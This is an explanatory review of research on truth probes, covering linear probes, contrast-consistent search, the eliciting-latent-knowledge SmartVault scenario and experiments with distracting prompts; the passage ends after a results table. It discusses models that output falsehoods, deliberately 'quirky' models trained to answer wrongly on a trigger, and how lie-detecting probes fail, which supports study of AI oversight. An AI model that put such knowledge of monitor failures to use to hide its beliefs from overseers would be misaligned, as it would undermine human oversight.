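# Whether truth probes read a language model's own belief, claims in the prompt, or a simulated speaker's belief

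## What a truth probe is and what else it might be reading

A truth probe is a small classifier that researchers train to tell true statements from false ones, using the numbers a language model computes while processing a statement rather than the words themselves. It outputs a score, high for "true" and low for "false". Researchers are interested in these scores because a language model's text is an unreliable guide to what the model has learned. A model may produce a falsehood because the prompt calls for one, because it is imitating a character, or because its training rewarded pleasing answers. A probe might reveal when the text differs from what the model has learned, but that depends on what the score tracks, which may be something other than the model's own assessment of the facts.

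### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes the model's basic job as estimating which token is likely to come next, given the tokens so far. The model is a probability distribution P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ). To write a sentence, the software draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the text and repeats.

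A language model passes text through a stack of layers to make its prediction. Each layer holds a list of numbers for every token, called the token's activations, updates it using the lists for earlier tokens, and passes the result to the next layer. A token's activations can draw on earlier tokens but not later ones, so in "The city of Paris is in France." only the full stop's activations can draw on the whole sentence. Truth probes usually read the activations there. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) probed Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small model from Meta with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token at each layer. At a given layer of this model, the full stop's activations represent the sentence as a single point in a space of 4,096 dimensions.

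*Understanding Large Language Models*, a 2026 overview, traces probing to neuroscience, where researchers train classifiers on brain scans to decode what a person's brain represents at a given moment. Probing a language model is easier because researchers can measure every activation exactly.

### How researchers train a probe and score it

To build a truth probe, a researcher starts with a few hundred or a few thousand sentences already known to be true or false. The researcher runs each sentence through the model, saves the activations h at one layer and one token, and labels them 1 for true or 0 for false. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds the results to get a score, written w · h. The weights w define a direction in activation space, called the truth direction, and the score is the sentence's position along it.

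Two ways of choosing the direction dominate. Logistic regression turns the sum into a probability,

p = σ(w · h), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ),

and a computer adjusts w until p comes as close as possible to 1 for the true sentences and to 0 for the false ones. The other method, difference in means, needs no adjusting at all. It averages the activations of the true sentences (μ⁺), averages those of the false ones (μ⁻), and takes the line from one average to the other:

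θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻, with the score σ(θ · h).

In both cases researchers normally subtract the overall average from the activations beforehand.

Logistic regression and the difference of means can give different directions. This can happen when the sentences also vary in a second feature, such as topic, whose direction in activation space is not at right angles to the truth direction. Logistic regression tilts w to cancel the interference, which separates true from false sentences better but makes w a worse estimate of the direction the model itself uses. If topic is balanced between the true and false sentences, it cancels when one average is subtracted from the other, so it doesn't affect θ. Neither method can remove a feature that varies with truth throughout the training sentences, and such features cause most of the problems with truth probes.

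The usual measure of success is AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen true sentence above a randomly chosen false one. If two true sentences score 3 and 1, and two false ones score 2 and 0, the true sentence scores higher in three of the four possible pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means chance. A value of 0 means that every false sentence scores above every true one, which is more informative than chance because the probe must be reading something related to truth in those sentences. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France", and from layer 4 onwards these separated new true and false sentences of that form almost perfectly. On negated sentences ("The city of Paris is not in Australia"), the same probes had an AUROC close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, and recovered only in the middle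 layers. The early-layer probes had probably learned something closer to "this city and this country go together".

### The standard probe of 2023

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested two early truth probes in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* and found that both failed to generalise "in very basic ways". They also doubted, on conceptual grounds, that such methods could measure belief at all. Marks and Tegmark (2023) answered the empirical objection in *The Geometry of Truth*, and their design became standard.

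The datasets contain simple sentences about which the models almost certainly had the relevant knowledge, such as "The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine", "The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'", and "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". Each dataset used one template and covered one topic, and further datasets negated the sentences or joined two of them with "and" or "or". Each city appeared in one true sentence and one false one, and each country appeared about as often in false sentences as in true ones, so a sentence ending in "China" was no more likely to be false than any other.

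To choose where the probes should read, the researchers gave the model a prompt that ended with the false statement that Chicago is in Canada and a request to label it. They then replaced single activations with those from a run where the city was Toronto. Replacing activations over the statement's last word or its full stop strongly shifted the model's answer between "TRUE" and "FALSE", so they had the probes read at the full stop.

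The main test was whether probes trained on one dataset could classify statements in another with different wording and a different topic. On the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-2, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers classified the Spanish translations as true or false with more than 95% accuracy. Marks and Tegmark also checked whether the probes had merely learned which text is probable. After "The city of Paris is not in", the most likely country is France, which makes the sentence false. Across the negated translations, truth and probability had a correlation of −0.89 in the largest model. Truth probes still did well there, whereas probes trained on probable and improbable text did worse than chance on datasets of this kind.

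A re-check, *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), measured how much of the transfer a classifier could achieve from the wording alone, without activations. After training on city sentences and their negations, the wording-only classifier got 50% of the negated Spanish sentences right, against 96% and 99% for the published probes. The probes did far worse on one other transfer, when trained on "x is larger than y" and tested on "x is smaller than y". Their accuracy was 7% on the 13-billion-parameter model and 55% on the 70-billion-parameter one, compared with 0% for the wording-only classifier. Marks and Tegmark's remedy was to train on statements together with their opposites.

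Their last piece of evidence was an intervention. They gave the model two labelled Spanish sentences and then a third to label. They added the truth direction to the activations of a false statement, or subtracted it from those of a true one, and measured how far the answer moved. On their scale, 0 means no effect, and 1 means the model labelled the false statement "TRUE" as confidently as it would a true one. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the difference-in-means direction trained on cities and negated cities scored 0.85 from false to true and 0.97 from true to false. Logistic regression scored 0.33 and 0.52, though it classified statements about as accurately.

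So the model uses something along that direction, but it is less certain what. The same intervention with a direction learned from merely probable and improbable text scored 0.70 and 0.54, which Marks and Tegmark could not explain. The model also had to output a label, so a direction that represented "the label this prompt calls for" would have passed the test too.

The method is still in use. Poulis and colleagues train on the city sentences, *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026) reuses both the datasets and the difference-in-means probe, and *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) builds the same kind of probe for medical questions.

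### Five readings of one score

Marks and Tegmark were open about a gap in their evidence. Because every statement was simple and uncontroversial, they wrote, they could not separate truth from near neighbours such as "commonly believed". They also set aside compliance, the case in which a model gives a false answer because someone asked for one. With the other suspects that later studies have raised, this leaves five serious readings of a high score:

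- **Own belief**: the model's assessment of the claim about the real world, which holds whatever the prompt contains and whoever is speaking, if the model has such a thing.
- **Context-stated claim**: something the prompt asserts or implies.
- **Attributed belief**: what the model represents a particular character, user or speaker as believing.
- **Prescribed answer**: the answer that the instructions, role or training call for at this point, true or not.
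- **Common belief**: what most people would accept.

An invented example distinguishes these possibilities. Suppose a model has learned that the capital of Australia is Canberra, and its prompt reads: "Marta is planning a trip to Australia. Her guidebook calls Sydney the capital of the country, and Marta trusts her guidebook." The statement "Sydney is the capital of Australia" follows, and a probe scores it.

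| What the probe reads | "Sydney is the capital of Australia", after the text about Marta | "Paris is the capital of France", with no context |
|---|---|---|
| Own belief | False | True |
| Context-stated claim | True, on the guidebook's word | True |
| Attributed belief (Marta's) | True | True |
| Prescribed answer | False, since an assistant's training calls for the correct capital | True |
| Common belief | Probably true, as Sydney is a frequent wrong guess | True |

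Small changes to the prompt separate the readings that still agree. Adding "Answer as Marta would" makes "true" the prescribed answer, so only the model's own belief gives "false". If the prompt says that Marta thinks the guidebook is mistaken and the capital is Melbourne, her belief no longer supports the statement, but the guidebook's claim in the prompt still does.

The right-hand column needs explaining, because a bare sentence about Paris comes with no guidebook and no Marta. A probe that recorded only what the prompt asserts would be useless on such sentences, and training would eliminate it. The remaining version follows the prompt when the prompt is relevant and otherwise relies on general knowledge. Similarly, a probe for the speaker's belief can default to what an ordinary, well-informed speaker would believe. Both would then classify "Paris is the capital of France" as true and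 "Paris is the capital of Italy" as false, as a probe for the model's own belief would.

Training on plain facts therefore cannot show which of the five readings a probe has learned, because all five fit the labels equally well. Adding more facts of the same kind would not help, and neither would putting the sentences in a context that always pointed to the truth. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) make this point in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* about a probe trained only on cases where the model answers truthfully. Such a probe might detect the correct answer or "what the model will output".

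The same probe can appear to track prescribed answers in one setting and facts in another. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Marks and Tegmark's city and translation sentences, then tested it on sums. The prompt asked Llama 3.3 70B for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe compared a correct answer in the wrong format, "(13)", with a wrong answer in the right format, "[11]". Its AUROC was 0.070, meaning it nearly always scored the wrong answer higher when that answer followed the formatting instruction. A version trained in chat format did little better, at 0.105. Bracket formatting is only a narrow example of what a role might prescribe, though. In another test, the prompt contained a scoring rule that rewarded false answers, along with examples that followed the rule, and the first probe still ranked the true answers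 higher, with an AUROC of 0.982.

### The diamond and the camera

Christiano, Cotra and Xu described this worry before these probes existed, in the 2021 Alignment Research Center report *Eliciting latent knowledge*. They imagined the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that guards a diamond. An AI system predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and people approve the sequences whose predicted video looks good. But some sequences would let a thief swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera without making the video look any worse. To predict that video correctly, the system must have represented the tampering somewhere. Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of getting such information out of the system.

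A natural plan is to add a component, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?". People train it on easy scenarios where they are sure of the answer and hope that it stays honest on hard ones. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would both perform perfectly in training. The direct translator converts what the predictor has worked out into human terms. The human simulator gives the answer a person would reach from watching the video. Their answers differ only when the video would fool the person, and people cannot label those cases. If the labellers make mistakes, the human simulator fits the data better because it reproduces them.

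A truth probe is a very simple reporter, and its labels also come from people. The human simulator corresponds to the attributed-belief reading, with the labeller in Marta's place. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) add that nobody has a well-defined procedure for labelling what a model knows, as opposed to what people know or think it knows. One way to avoid relying on labels is contrast-consistent search (CCS), which looks for scores that are consistent between a statement and its negation.

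Christiano and colleagues wanted a training method that works even in the worst case, so the SmartVault argument only had to show that a failure was conceivable. They did not claim that training would actually produce the human simulator. A linear probe is also more limited than their reporter, because it cannot work out what a person would think and can only pick this up if the model already represents it linearly.

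### Models as simulators of many speakers

There are good reasons to think that models represent what a simulated speaker believes. Language models are trained on text from millions of people who disagree, and estimating what a document's author believes helps predict the next word. Andreas (2022) simulated this situation on a small scale in *Language Models as Agent Models*, using an artificial encyclopedia with three types of author. The first type believed one set of propositions, the second believed another set, and the third believed everything in both, including the contradictions. Each article had a single author, whom the text did not identify. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 of these articles. A linear classifier could then tell the author's type with 98% accuracy from the network's activations at the fifth token of an article. When Andreas set the network's starting activations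 to the average for the first type, 89% of the propositions it produced were ones that type believed.

A probe on this network could detect who was speaking, and therefore what the speaker believed, but it could hardly detect what the network itself believed. Andreas similarly argues that when a model is trained on text by authors with incompatible beliefs, there is no reason to expect the model as a whole to have a belief about a given proposition.

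That goes further than the miniature can support. The writers in it disagreed symmetrically and nothing in its world settled who was right, so a record of the facts would not have helped prediction. In real text, writers mostly agree about where Paris is, and tracking the facts helps predict what well-informed people write. One of Andreas's examples is consistent with this. GPT-3 continued a story about Pat, who has never seen objects dropped in a vacuum. It wrote that Pat predicted a bowling ball would land before a leaf, then added that the prediction was incorrect. The output distinguished Pat's belief from the physics. A model may well represent both, along with much else. Farquhar and colleagues expect features for the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people, since these all help predict internet text.

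Shanahan and colleagues make a stronger claim. They describe the model as a simulator that can play many characters, and hold that the simulator itself has no beliefs, "not even simulated versions". On this view, a chatbot that names Paris as the capital of France is staying in character as a knowledgeable assistant. If its training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup and it names France as the champions, it is playing that assistant from the standpoint of 2018. A truth probe that works on plain facts would therefore be reading the character the model is playing.

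In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose a newer, more guarded version of the idea. They suggest that models learn to simulate many characters in initial training, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. Anthropic's summary of the work leaves open whether later training also gives models goals and agency that belong to no character, and whether the account will hold for models with longer and more intensive training. If the Assistant is one more character, "own belief" in the table could be the attributed belief of the character the model plays most often. Von Klinski and colleagues allow for this in their definitions. They use "default belief" for the stance the ordinary assistant takes consistently when it has no incentive to lie, and they count any statement that contradicts it as a lie, even when the model is playing a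 character who would sincerely mean it.

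## Proofs that consistency alone does not pick out knowledge

Unlike the probes described so far, contrast-consistent search (CCS) does not learn from human labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, based it on the idea that truth is logically consistent, so the answer to a clear question cannot be both "yes" and "no". If a model represents which answers are true, that representation should be consistent in the same way, and CCS searches the activations for a direction that is.

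### How CCS works

The method starts from a list of yes/no questions, and nobody needs to know the answers. Each question becomes a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The researchers run both texts through the model and save the activations at the last token.

The two texts now have different final words, and one is true while the other is false. The difference in final word is much easier to detect, but it is useless. To remove it, Burns and colleagues average the activations of all the "Yes" texts and subtract that average from each of them, then do the same for the "No" texts. They call this step normalisation. If one activation tends to be around 5 in "Yes" texts and around 1 in "No" texts, it centres on 0 in both after normalisation. The activations should still reflect how each text differs from others with the same ending, including whether that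 ending is the right answer.

A linear probe then gives each text a score between 0 and 1. Call the score of the "Yes" text p⁺ and that of the "No" text p⁻. Training adjusts the probe to make a penalty, the loss, as small as possible. The loss for one pair is the sum of two terms:

consistency = (p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)²

confidence = min(p⁺, p⁻)²

Scores of 0.9 and 0.2 add up to 1.1, which gives a consistency term of 0.01. The lower score is 0.2, so the confidence term is 0.04. Without the confidence term, a probe could score every text 0.5 and have no loss. With it, that probe has a loss of 0.25 per pair. The confidence term would not work alone either, because a probe that scored everything 0 would reduce it to zero. Burns and colleagues average the loss over all pairs, train from ten random starting points and keep the probe with the lowest loss.

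For a new question, they average p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ and take the answer to be "yes" if the average is above 0.5. For example, p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2 give an average of 0.85.

A probe that gave every false text a score near 1 and every true text a score near 0 would also have a low loss, so CCS sorts the questions into two groups without determining which group gets "yes". Burns and colleagues tried both assignments on the test questions and kept the more accurate one. This uses labels, though only for a single either/or choice, and it means that no probe can score below 50%. They also described a way to choose without labels, in principle. If two statements from different groups are joined with "and", the combined statement is false because one of the two must be false, so the group the probe puts it in is the false one.

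### What the first tests found

Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, including film and product reviews, news topics, story endings and common sense. CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers, corrected for their tendency to favour one label, and 83.7% for logistic regression trained with labels. These averages exclude one model, T0, because its training had included most of the datasets. The accuracy of CCS also varied with the prompt's wording about half as much as that of the models' own answers. On GPT-J, the only one of the six with the left-to-right design of current chatbots, CCS was 61.7% accurate and the model's own answers were 56.0% accurate.

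A CCS probe trained only on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy across the datasets, so the probes were not just learning quirks of one dataset, such as "positive" being the right answer more often than "negative".

One test bears directly on whether CCS follows the model's own belief or the answer that the context calls for. The researchers put a series of absurd answers before each question, for example that the 1992 Olympics took place on the Moon. The accuracy of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This is fairly weak evidence that the probe tracks the truth while the output follows the examples. The accuracy of the other five models' answers changed by at most about three points. Correct answers in the same position had a similar effect, so the added text may have disrupted UnifiedQA's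 performance in general rather than prompted it to answer falsely. The CCS result also came from the part of UnifiedQA that processes the question. When CCS was applied to the part that produces the answer, its accuracy fell too, from 81.0% to 73.5%.

Burns and colleagues attributed the overall success to truth having consistency properties "that few other features in a language model are likely to satisfy". If they are right, a low loss is good evidence that a probe has found what the model knows. But one of their own comparisons gives some reason to doubt this explanation. They took the differences between the two texts of each pair and used the direction along which these varied most. This method reached 70.1% without any consistency requirement.

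### Every yes/no feature can satisfy the loss

Farquhar and colleagues proved that the claim about structure is wrong, at least for this loss. Their first theorem shows that for any yes/no feature of the questions, some probe has zero loss and answers that match the feature exactly. If the feature is 1 for a question, this probe gives the question's "Yes" text a score of 1 and its "No" text a score of 0. If the feature is 0, the scores are reversed.

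The feature can be as silly as a coin toss. Here are four questions, with heads as 1 and tails as 0:

| Question | Correct answer | Coin | p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Probe's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | Yes | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Is 22 + 59 = 237? | No | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Is Paris in France? | Yes | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Is the Moon larger than the Earth? | No | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | No |

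The probe gets two of the four questions right, which is chance, and its loss is perfect. Four questions allow sixteen patterns of answers. One of these is the correct pattern, and all sixteen have a loss of zero. (Real probes cannot output exactly 0 or 1, so in practice they can only get very close to zero.)

The second theorem shows that truth has no advantage even among real probes, which never reach the ideal. For any probe and any desired pattern of answers, there is another probe that gives those answers and has the same loss. The new probe keeps the original's two scores wherever they already give the desired answer, and replaces each score with one minus itself everywhere else.

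Suppose the probe answers "yes" for the pair with scores 0.9 and 0.2, but the desired answer is "no". Flipping the scores gives 0.1 and 0.8, and the average that determines the answer drops from 0.85 to 0.15. The scores add up to 1.1 before the flip and 0.9 after it. Both sums are 0.1 away from 1, so the consistency term is 0.01 both times. The confidence term as Burns and colleagues wrote it falls from 0.04 to 0.01, because the lower score falls from 0.2 to 0.1.

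That change comes from a quirk of the original formula, which checks for scores near 0 and takes no account of scores near 1. It creates a slight pull downwards. If a probe had to give every text the same score, the best choice would be 0.4 rather than 0.5. Farquhar and colleagues saw no reason to want this, and they prove the theorem for a symmetrised confidence term:

min(p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺, 1 − p⁻)²

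Flipping a pair's scores only changes the order of these four numbers. In the example they are 0.9, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.8 before the flip and 0.1, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.2 after it, so the term is 0.01 both times. The same reasoning works for any scores, which is essentially the whole proof. The first theorem holds with either version of the term.

### Which feature training finds

Both theorems concern which probes exist. Farquhar and colleagues point out that training may not find these probes and that a linear probe may not be able to express them. The coin toss is an example, because nothing in the activations records how the coin landed. A linear probe might memorise the tosses for its training questions, particularly if the model has more activations per token than there are training texts, but it would do no better than chance on new questions.

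Features that the model does represent are a more serious alternative to truth, but only some of them give a low loss. Suppose a probe detected whether a question mentions an animal. It would give both texts of a pair the same score, so the scores would add up to about 0 or 2 and the consistency term would be close to its maximum. To get a low loss, the probe needs a direction that combines the feature with the final word, giving high scores to animal questions ending in "Yes" and to other questions ending in "No". Truth also has this form, since a text is true if the right answer is yes and it ends in "Yes", or if the right answer is no and it ends in "No". In practice, the result therefore depends on which combinations the model represents linearly and how prominent they are. Farquhar and colleagues inserted random words and a character's opinion into prompts, and showed that CCS can find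 these features.

Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, tested the two terms of the CCS loss separately. They used Llama-2-7B and five datasets on which ordinary CCS reaches accuracies from 87% to 100%. When they trained with the confidence term alone, accuracy stayed between 81% and 100%. With the consistency term alone, it fell to between 60% and 70%. Accuracy hardly improved when they prevented the consistency-only probes from outputting 0.5 for everything without using the confidence term, so that solution does not seem to explain most of the drop.

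Their explanation is that the confidence term steers the probe towards directions along which the activations vary a lot, because only there can scores get near 0 and 1. In contrast pairs, the feature that separates the two texts is often among the largest sources of variation. A direction with hardly any variation gives every text a score near 0.5, so the two scores in a pair add up to about one whatever the texts say. They therefore propose measuring consistency relative to how much the activations vary. This turns the search into an eigenproblem, a standard calculation that needs no random starting points, and the resulting probe is about as accurate as CCS.

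This improves the search for whatever feature separates the two texts of a pair, but it doesn't show that the feature is truth. Schouten and Bloem themselves expect the consistency property to hold for any yes/no feature. I think CCS's good results are likewise evidence that truth was prominent in those datasets, and much weaker evidence that consistency singled it out.

Levinstein and Herrmann had already found a case where a feature other than truth was more prominent. They made contrast pairs from plain sentences and their negations, such as "The earth orbits the sun" and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", and trained CCS probes on LLaMA 30B. The loss was very low, yet accuracy was between 50% and 57%, where 50% is the minimum possible. At the last layer, the probe detected negation instead of truth. Its average score was 0.968 for sentences without a negation and 0.035 for those with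 one, although about half of each kind were true. Normalisation should have prevented this, but subtracting an average removes only the simplest trace of a word. These probes were small neural networks, which are more flexible than linear probes and can use what is left.

The other probe Levinstein and Herrmann tested, a small neural network that Azaria and Mitchell had designed to learn from labelled statements, also failed on negated statements. On scientific facts that were not in its training data, it was right 81% to 83% of the time, depending on the layer. On negated versions of such facts, it was right only 37% to 41% of the time. When they added the original facts and 550 labelled negations about companies to the training data, accuracy on the negated facts rose only to between 53% and 60%. They concluded that the probe had learned something that correlates with truth in ordinary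 sentences but not in negated ones. Marks and Tegmark's linear probes, however, later handled negated sentences.

### Why more rules do not exclude a coherent speaker

A natural response is to demand more than consistency between "yes" and "no". Levinstein and Herrmann argue that this would not be enough, even if a probe's scores obeyed all the laws of probability. Let x be a statement and C the claim that x is commonly believed. Then

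Pr(x and C) + Pr(not x, or not C) = 1,

because exactly one of the two must hold. A probe that gives the first quantity to a statement and the second to its negation is therefore perfectly consistent, and what it detects is "true and commonly believed". The same works for any other property in place of C. Labels on uncontroversial sentences leave a matching ambiguity.

The example is a little contrived, because the probe has to treat a negated sentence differently from a plain one. A more natural example is a probe that tracks whether most people believe a statement. When a majority believes either the statement or its negation, the probe scores the one they believe 1 and the other 0, so the scores sum to 1, as consistency requires.

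Further rules can exclude some of these rivals. Suppose one person believes both A and B, a second believes only A, and a third believes only B. Most believe A and most believe B, but only one believes "A and B". A rule that accepting A and B separately requires accepting "A and B" would therefore exclude majority opinion.

A consistency test would not rule out Marta, the traveller whose guidebook calls Sydney the capital of Australia. She accepts that Sydney is the capital, denies that Canberra is, and accepts that Paris is the capital of France. She is wrong about one fact, but her beliefs can still satisfy every law of logic and probability. Farquhar and colleagues make this argument about future methods. They expect extra rules to deal with trivial distractions such as random words. But they argue that powerful models can probably simulate what other agents believe, and that a feature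 representing a coherent agent's beliefs will pass the same tests as knowledge. They present this as speculation, unlike their two theorems.

Real people contradict themselves, so strict consistency rules might exclude an accurate simulation of an inconsistent speaker. But a model's own assessment of the facts, if it has one, could be just as inconsistent, and the rules would then count against what the researcher wants to find.

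### Could researchers list the candidates?

Burns has a different answer, which is to accept that there will be several truth-like features and try to find them all. After finding one, a researcher would search for another that also has a low loss but is uncorrelated with the first, then repeat the process. Burns expects the list to be short. A model may often benefit from representing whether a statement is true and whether a person would say it is true, but it would gain little from representing what one particular celebrity thinks unless the prompt mentions that person. If two candidates remained, one more piece of information would be enough to choose between them, and Burns thinks even about a thousand candidates would be manageable.

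That last piece of information could come from questions that no human can answer. On those, a feature for what people would say should be near 50%, while the beliefs of a model that knows more than people should be confident one way or the other. This test requires a model with such knowledge, and it distinguishes the model's belief only from the beliefs of ordinary people. A simulated expert who knows as much as the model, but is mistaken on the question, would be just as confident.

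Huben, an early critic of CCS, doubted that the list of truth-like features would be short. Huben argued that because language models are good at role-play, they could have hundreds of these features, one for each political outlook or school of thought, which would agree on only some questions. Taking a vote among them would not help, since the majority may be wrong. Huben allowed that the model's own knowledge might have a stronger signal than the rest, and wanted that tested. Farquhar and colleagues also reject the idea of a short list, because models can represent a great many features and benefit from representing the beliefs of many groups and people.

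Neither side had counted the features. The number may well depend on the prompt, because a model is less likely to represent anyone's opinion when the prompt only asks about cats than when it also describes Marta. If so, a list of candidates made with one set of prompts could miss some that appear with another.

Researchers are still looking for methods that don't rely on human labels for hard questions. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (March 2026) built datasets around three difficulties that such methods would realistically face. They tested existing techniques, combinations of several unsupervised predictors, and mixtures of unsupervised training with labels from easier questions. The combinations sometimes did better, but no technique performed reliably on all three difficulties.

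## Experiments that add a distracting word or opinion to the prompt

The theorems don't show which of the many low-loss probes training will find in practice. To test this, Farquhar and colleagues added distractors (features unrelated to the right answer) to the prompts and checked whether the probes separated the questions by the right answer or by the distractor.

The experiments used three models. Chinchilla-70B is a large model with the same left-to-right design as current chatbots. T5-11B is an older, smaller model in which an encoder processes the text and a decoder generates the answer. T5-FLAN-XXL is T5-11B after extra training to follow instructions. The probes used activations from layer 30 of Chinchilla's 80 layers and from the output of T5's encoder. Most of the questions came from three datasets: IMDb (is this film review positive or negative?), BoolQ (yes/no questions about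 a passage) and DBpedia (which of two topics is this text about?).

Farquhar and colleagues compared CCS with four other ways of turning contrast pairs into a classifier. Principal component analysis (PCA), a simple method also used in the original tests, finds the direction along which the differences between paired texts vary most. K-means sorts the same differences into two groups, placing each in the group whose average is nearest. Neither method uses labels. Untrained probes with random weights and logistic regression trained with labels provided lower and upper reference points for accuracy. The researchers ran every method 50 times with different random seeds and reported all the results, rather than only those of the lowest-loss probe. As in the original tests, methods without labels normally could not score below 50%.

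### A meaningless last word

In the first experiment, Farquhar and colleagues made a pair of texts from each film review. Each text contained the review and a sentence giving its sentiment, which was "positive" in one text and "negative" in the other. After that sentence, they added the same word to both texts, "Banana" for a random half of the reviews and "Shed" for the rest.

Without the extra word, CCS, PCA and k-means all classified the reviews well on Chinchilla. When the word was added, their accuracy on sentiment fell to 50%. PCA and k-means separated the Banana reviews from the Shed reviews instead. The 50 CCS probes differed only in their starting weights, but their results fell into two groups, and a substantial number of the probes separated the reviews perfectly by word.

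To get a low loss this way, a probe must use a direction that combines the extra word with the label. For example, the direction could give "positive" a high score when the word is Banana and "negative" a high score when the word is Shed.

Logistic regression worked well in all of these experiments, so the right answer was still in the activations. Farquhar and colleagues measured its accuracy on its own training data, which inflates the figure, but Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) later reran the experiment on a different model, Mistral-7B, in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*. There, logistic regression was 94% accurate on new reviews with random words attached. The random words therefore cause a search without labels to find the wrong direction, but they don't stop the model from representing the sentiment.

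The effect also depended on the data and the model. On DBpedia, the right answer was more prominent than the extra word in Chinchilla's activations, so PCA and k-means stayed accurate, while CCS sometimes found the answer and sometimes the word. The words affected T5-FLAN-XXL less than the other two models, though some of its CCS probes still detected them.

### Alice's stated opinion

Real datasets rarely contain a random word like "Banana", so the second experiment used an opinion instead. The prompt describes Alice as an expert on the sentiment of film reviews and includes the line "Everyone agrees with her, and they always copy her answers." After the review, it has either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", chosen at random, followed by the question "What do you think?" It ends with "I think it is positive" or "I think it is negative".

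On Chinchilla, the unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately and the sentiment of the review poorly. This time CCS did so consistently across seeds. Results were similar at other layers and for most combinations of model and dataset. One mention of the opinion was enough for Chinchilla and T5-11B. For T5-FLAN-XXL, Farquhar and colleagues had to repeat it emphatically, adding sentences such as "She is sure you also think it is positive" and "She says it's clearly positive". They used five mentions in their main test of that model. They suspect that instruction training made this model more robust.

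Farquhar and colleagues give a simpler explanation in a footnote for these results, which seem to show a probe reading an attributed belief. Alice's opinion and the final answer each contain the word "positive" or "negative". A probe that gave a high score whenever the two words matched would produce exactly the same results as one that read Alice's opinion.

To separate the two explanations, researchers would need prompts in which the word and the opinion disagree. In "Alice doubts that it is positive", the word is "positive" but the opinion is negative. Researchers could train probes on the original prompts and test them on these without retraining. A word-matching probe should give the higher score to the text ending in "positive", while a probe for Alice's opinion should give it to the text ending in "negative". Retraining on the new prompts would undermine the test, because the search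 might find a different feature. Another version could avoid the label words and have Alice say that she wants her two hours back. This is a weaker control, since a probe that compared the general tone of the two sentences would still pass.

A probe that passed might still not be reading Alice's belief. Everyone in the prompt copies Alice, so her opinion is also the answer that fits the prompt's pattern after "I think it is". Changing the prompt so that the speaker always disagrees with her would separate her belief from that answer. Laurito and colleagues provide a little evidence on whether models copy her. They gave the same kind of prompt to six smaller models, but only Phi-3 was good at the task without Alice's opinion. Adding her opinion changed the accuracy of Phi-3's own answers from 93% to 92%, so Phi-3, at least, wasn't copying her.

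### An opinion the prompt only implies

In the third experiment, the prompt contains three worked examples in which Alice chooses between two topics for a text, but it never includes her view of the text in question. In the default version, she is right every time. In the modified version, she is right about an album and wrong about two companies, and the prompt includes an explanation that she is an anti-capitalist who avoids saying "Company". The text in question comes fourth and ends with 'Alice says "Choice 1"' or 'Alice says "Choice 2"'. Half of these final texts are about companies.

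Here Farquhar and colleagues used only the other topics to decide which group of texts counts as "true". A probe that matched Alice's answers would therefore be right about those topics and wrong about companies, and its accuracy on companies could fall to zero. On Chinchilla, almost half of the CCS probes behaved this way, while the rest stayed accurate. PCA and k-means also mostly classified texts about companies correctly, but the researchers still consider these methods sensitive to the modified prompt because it made the split between companies and other topics more prominent in the activations.

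Word matching can't explain this result, because the prompt contains no opinion to match. But it is not clear that it involves Alice's beliefs either. The Alice of this prompt knows perfectly well which texts are about companies and refuses to say so. If the text is about a company and is listed under Choice 1, then 'Alice says "Choice 2"' is a correct prediction about Alice. The probes that went along with her were probably reading the prescribed answer, or what a character would say. (Mallen and colleagues moved the errors from the prompt into the model, by training models to answer wrongly whenever the name Bob appears.)

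The effect has also been hard to find in other models. Probes on T5-FLAN-XXL were accurate with both prompts. Probes on T5-11B were about 60% accurate on the other topics even with the default prompt, and seem to have learned mainly whether a text was about a company.

Laurito and colleagues tried three more models and could not reproduce it. On Mistral-7B, most CCS probes were highly accurate on company texts despite Alice's examples, a few were near chance, and none came close to zero. PCA got every company text right. The models' own answers, however, did change:

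| Accuracy of the model's own answers on company texts | Alice always right | Alice wrong about companies |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 96% | 39% |
| Llama-3-8B | 97% | 17% |
| Phi-2 | 98% | 39% |

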